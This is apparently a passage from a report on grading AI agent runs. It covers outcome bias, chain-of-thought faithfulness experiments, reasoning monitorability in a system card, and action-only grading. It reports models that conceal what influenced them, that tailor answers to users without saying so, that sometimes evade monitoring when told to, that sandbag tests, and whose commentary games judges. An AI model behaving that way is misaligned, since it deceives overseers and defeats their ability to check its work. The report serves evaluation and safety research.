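Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the model trained on the highest-scoring runs solved 138, compared with 124 for random runs and 109 for the lowest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues trained each model only once, and retraining on the same data could easily change the results by several tasks, so the 14-task gap between the highest-scoring and random sets is weak evidence. The 29-task gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring sets is more convincing, and the three sets rank as one would expect if process quality mattered. Length doesn't seem to explain the gain, since most of it remained after matching the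 random set's lengths.

Li and colleagues also report a larger benefit on the hardest tasks, where the rate rose from 2.2% to 6.7%. These percentages correspond to one and three tasks out of 45, too few to support the claim.

When Li and colleagues removed their check on logical consistency, which compares an agent's stated intentions with its actions, and selected new runs for training, the model solved only 23.0% of tasks. This was the largest drop from removing any of the three main groups of measures. It may mean that a model learns better from runs in which the agent did what it said. But the result is worse than with random selection, which is surprising because the remaining measures were supposed to identify good runs. Chance variation between training runs could account for part of it.

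The GPT-4o judge chose slightly better examples than the program, but using it on the 38,382 runs cost an estimated $2,750, or about 7 cents each. Scoring the full collection of 258,134 runs with the program would cost an estimated 10 to 20 cents in total. A cheap process grade therefore seems nearly as useful as a judge for selecting training data.

The model trained on the highest-scoring runs also took fewer steps per task, averaging 51, compared with 58 for the random set and 63 for the lowest-scoring set. However, it varied its response to errors less than the model trained on random runs, even though its training examples showed good recovery by that measure.

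These results concern the value of a run as a training example. None of the studies tested whether an agent with many flawed successes fails more often when the task changes slightly, which a company choosing an agent would want to know. An evaluator could test this by grading an agent's successful refunds, changing one fact in each order, rerunning the agent, and comparing how often it makes a wrong payment on orders where its first run was graded well and on those where it was graded badly.

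### Whether graders should see the result

Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, would especially distort the results of these studies. Baron and Hershey found this bias in people's ratings of medical decisions and gambles. A grader who has it will excuse some flawed runs that succeeded and find fault with some sound runs that failed. The studies set out to find these two kinds of run, and the bias makes them count too few of both. It also makes process grades appear to predict outcomes better than they do, because the outcomes influenced the grades.

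The three studies handled this differently. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the task's ground truth, such as the actions the benchmark expected. This probably helped the judge detect wrong actions, but it may also have made it more lenient toward runs that took the expected actions. If so, the share of voided successes is too low. AGENTLENS openly adds its 10 points for passing, so anyone can subtract them.

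Li and colleagues avoided the problem in a separate check of their score by comparing only successful runs of the same task, so knowing that both runs had passed could not have favoured either one. Five software engineering students judged 900 pairs without seeing the scores, and each pair appeared in both orders. In 724 pairs the verdict was the same both times, and the students agreed with the score on 78.7% of these. In the other 176 the verdict changed with the order, so the students consistently agreed with the score on 63% of all pairs.

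Hiding the result can make it harder for a grader to find real faults. A grader who knows that a customer received $12 too much will look harder at how the agent chose the amount. The result can also be legitimate evidence about the decision if the grader lacks information that the agent had. In Baron and Hershey's studies, the students knew everything the decision maker knew, so a bad result gave them no reason to think less of the decision.

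The result is also difficult to hide from the grader. Removing the final answer from the trace is not enough, because a coding agent often runs the tests in its last few steps, and a satisfied customer may thank a support agent. The grader should see each step with only what came before it, although this requires more calls to the grader.

A practical compromise is to grade twice. The grader first scores each step without seeing the later ones and saves those grades. It then sees the ending and may revise a grade, but only by citing something the agent could have known at that step. For example, if the agent refunded the full price, the grader could lower the grade because the policy listed a $12 fee, but not because the customer was overpaid.

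An evaluator can also measure the bias directly by giving a judge two copies of the same run with different endings. One copy ends with an audit note that the unchecked refund was correct, and the other with a note that it was $12 too high. The skipped check is the same mistake in both copies, so any difference in its grade comes from the ending.

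## Experiments on whether written reasoning can be trusted as evidence

Many graders read an agent's thoughts as well as its actions. Groundedness checks help them judge whether the reasoning is sound as written. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it is what led the agent to act, which is a separate question from whether it is sound.

Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent pay a refund at once or after the headphones come back, and the customer's profile shows 200,000 followers on social media. The agent writes "The order is 12 days old and the check authorised $80, so refund it now" and pays. Every fact is right and the policy permits the payment. But if the same agent makes customers without followers wait, it chose the timing because of her follower count and left that out of its written reasoning, which nobody could discover from the trace of her case alone.

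### Two experimental designs

Researchers can't observe an agent's reasons directly, so they change something and see what follows.

| Design | In the refund | Sign of unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input | Delete the follower count and rerun the agent | The timing changes, but the reasoning never mentioned followers |
| Change the reasoning | Replace "refund it now" with "wait for the return" | The agent still pays at once |

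The first design tests whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the agent's action, and the second tests whether the action depends on that reasoning, so an agent can fail one test and pass the other.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues used the first design in 2023. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a biasing feature of the prompt influenced models' answers, which the models then justified without acknowledging the bias. A typical hint in such tests is that an expert thinks the answer is B.

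Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, mention the hints they rely on. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* and *Mind the GAP* (2026) both report that the models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they relied on one. This single figure doesn't show whether the rate differed between models or kinds of hint.

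Agents also pick up hints from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included a clue to the user's views. The same clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some clues stated the user's views, while others, such as emails, required the model to infer them.

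If F is the share of answers that took the user's side, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the response, then the share that silently took the user's side is:

U = F × (1 − V)

For example, if F is 50% and V is 60%, U is 20%. When the clue came from a tool, V was lower for all 15 models, by 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B), and U was 3 to 21 points higher. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views. The follower count is one of these harder clues because it reaches the agent as a raw fact in a tool result.

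Some of the silent cases may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and answers took the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time, so a model could have chosen that side for other reasons. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm side without the clue. But if clues from tools also influence models less, a larger share of the matches with those clues would be coincidences, which would widen the gap.

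Instructing the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in U between clues from tools and clues from users for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting clues from the user.

The reasoning also helped a judge model only a little. GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and scored how far each answer catered to the user. Given one run that followed a clue and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 71% to 73% of the time. The reasoning accounted for 1 to 2 percentage points of that accuracy when the clue came from the user, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning with either kind of clue.

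### Whether actions follow the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) established the second design. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such changes, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

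*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applied the design to an agent that moves log files into an archive but must never move a locked one. The researchers made two copies of each run's history that differed only in whether one file was locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each copy, and they then swapped the two texts. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file in 114 such pairs.

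| Reasoning before the command | File locked | File unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 |
| Its own | 0 | 45 |
| Written for the other copy | 43 | At most 2 |

The agent acted on the reasoning it had, even when the history showed that the file was locked. The content of the reasoning mattered, not just the presence of extra text. In a related test, the agent broke the rule in 3 of 52 attempted moves when it had its own reasoning, and in 27 of 58 when a row of dots of the same length replaced it.

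A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved similarly here but not in a harder version, where the lock had changed during the run and the agent had to work out its current state. In that version, it moved the locked file in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped text. The results come from two small models from one developer in a toy environment, so they show that actions can depend on written reasoning, but not that they usually do.

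Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning rather than each stated fact, so a false statement in a thought may have no effect on the action. A grader who compares thoughts with actions should look for the stated decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out their stated decisions but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch rate varied about tenfold depending on whether the software looked for typical phrases or the agent marked its decision with a tag.

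These results are compatible with those on hints. The follower count could lead the agent to write "refund it now", and the agent could then pay the refund because it had written that. The action would depend on the written thought, even though the thought did not mention the follower count.

Graders also struggle to tell which thoughts matter. Du and colleagues measured the importance of a step in a mathematics solution as:

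A = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before it)

Researchers estimated each probability from 50 fresh continuations. In one solution, the model asked twice whether it had made an error. The first check changed nothing, but in the second the model found a wrong sign, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. The two questions look equally useful as written. Capable judges identified important steps better than a simple baseline did, but much worse than the data allowed.

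A low score doesn't prove that a step has no effect on what the agent does. If an agent would write "confirm eligibility" in nearly every continuation, that step scores close to zero even though the later payment depends on it.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well a judge can tell from the available text what a model did or what influenced it. It differs from faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a judge could tell which answers a hint had changed, although seven analyses of the models' internals did not isolate how the hint worked.

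OpenAI gave its judge the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or both. When the judge saw only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, mainly because it wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence the judge needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length.

The gap remained in two tests. In one, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This is the same pattern as with the follower count, but in a far stronger model than those in the earlier experiments.

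Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from actions and outputs alone, but not always for reassuring reasons. In some tests its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, while in another it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol.

The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may read its own reasoning more easily than Astra's, so part of the difference between the models could come from the judge. For both models, judges that could see the reasoning still did substantially better than judges that saw only the actions.

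OpenAI also told Astra to evade monitoring, and it sometimes succeeded. It showed no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

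*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason briefly usually made their reasoning less faithful but left it about as easy to monitor. Where the reasoning did become harder to monitor, the decline was larger the more training had shortened it.

### When developers show only a summary

Outside evaluators often can't read the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models are designed to return only summaries, while Anthropic's interface has settings for the reasoning itself, a summary or neither. Apollo Research, a specialist tester, could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so when it tested Astra before release, it compared how often Astra wrote about being evaluated with the rate for GPT-5.5 instead.

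A summary can leave out information that the agent's full reasoning included. If the summary doesn't mention the follower count, the agent may have ignored the count, used it without mentioning it, or written about it in a passage that the summary omits. A contradiction between two thoughts may also come from the summary rather than the agent. The experiments above used full reasoning, so their rates don't apply to summaries.

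An evaluator with only a summary also can't use the second design, which requires editing or swapping the original text. The first design still works for actions, because anyone who can rerun the agent can delete the follower count and see whether the timing changes. The evaluator should record which kind of text the judge received, and should not treat an omission from a summary as evidence that the agent overlooked something.

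### Grading only actions and records

The alternative is to leave thoughts out entirely. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, grades only what an agent searched for, opened, cited and answered:

1. Software records a run of the agent in its normal environment.
2. From the record, it drafts a contract that lists what the agent must check, which sources it may use and up to what date.
3. A person corrects the draft.
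4. A program scores later runs against the contract, and always gives the same trace the same score.

Unlike a reference trace, the contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of calls, so it doesn't penalise valid routes. It covers three kinds of question, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Kind | Example | Weight of the answer | Weight of the evidence path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Is it true that nobody has refunded this order? The agent must search the payment records before it says yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
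| Perspective | Could the sales team have known about the defect on 5 March? | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Cause | Would the refund have happened without the complaint? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A is the answer score, P the score for the evidence path, w₁ and w₂ their weights, and v the rate at which tool calls broke a rule on access or dates, the total is:

S = (w₁ × A + w₂ × P) × (1 − v)²

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company. In one case, the agent said that nobody had created a certain page on a given day, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Its answer scored 0 and its evidence path scored 0.273, for a total of 0.191 (0.7 × 0.273). Two language models that judged the same response gave it 0.90 and 0.85.

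The judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, so the comparison counts less against them than it seems to. A judge that was also shown the tool calls might have noticed that the agent never opened the page. The agent's answer was also wrong, as in the paper's other two worked cases, so grading the answers alone would have caught all three failures. GroundEval is mainly meant to detect right answers that rest on improper evidence, but the paper gives no worked case of one.

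The scores need checking too, even though a program calculates them. In one of the other cases, the agent opened forbidden sources seven times, but its reported total of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, with no visible deduction for violations. The agent also scored lower with tools than without them on questions about cause (0.063 against 0.220) and absence (0.359 against 0.487). Flynt suggests that the wording of some questions gave clues to the answer. The agent may also have searched badly, or the contract may have rejected reasonable answers.

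GroundEval cannot detect a right action taken for a bad reason. The agent that favours customers with followers ran every check and paid the authorised amount, so it would get full marks. GroundEval also cannot detect when an agent opens a document but ignores it. The record omits evidence the developer put in the prompt beforehand. A contract drafted from one run omits any check the agent didn't make in that run, unless the reviewer adds it.

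Changing the records can partly fill this gap. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld the decisive evidence, and agents sometimes acted anyway. They reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence alone. If a refund agent pays even when the eligibility service returns nothing, its decision evidently doesn't depend on the check, whatever reasoning it writes.

### How much weight the reasoning deserves

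The case for treating written reasoning as evidence is strongest when a model's actions are ambiguous. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test, which may look the same as a model that lacks the ability. The case is also stronger for hard tasks, which a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, than for a simple choice such as when to pay a refund.

An admission is better evidence than a justification. An agent that writes "She has 200,000 followers, so pay now" reveals a motive that the payment alone doesn't show, whereas one that cites only the policy may still have acted out of favouritism. Even admissions need checking, though, as OpenAI's judge wrongly suspected some of Sol's coding runs because the reasoning described shortcuts that Sol later reversed.

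There are also good reasons to leave thoughts out of the grade. In Ghafouri's medical tests, judges did no better overall when they could see the agent's thoughts. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's commentary can sway judges even when its actions are unchanged. In training, rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it look better without improving how the agent acts. However, a grader that ignores thoughts misses faults that haven't yet affected an action, such as the misread return limit.

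Written reasoning is most useful as a lead to check against observations. A judge can first grade the actions and messages without seeing the thoughts, then read the thoughts for anything that needs investigation. A suspicious thought should lower the grade for conduct only if a tool result, a log or a rerun supports it. Because agents vary from run to run, a single rerun isn't enough. If the agent pays at once in 18 of 20 runs with the follower count and 7 of 20 without it, the count almost certainly affects the timing. If the rates are similar, the judge has little reason to lower the grade because of the remark.

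A groundedness score can still include the agent's written thoughts, as long as the evaluator reports it as a grade of the text. For adaptation and error recognition, the evaluator should give credit for what the agent did next, not for what it wrote.
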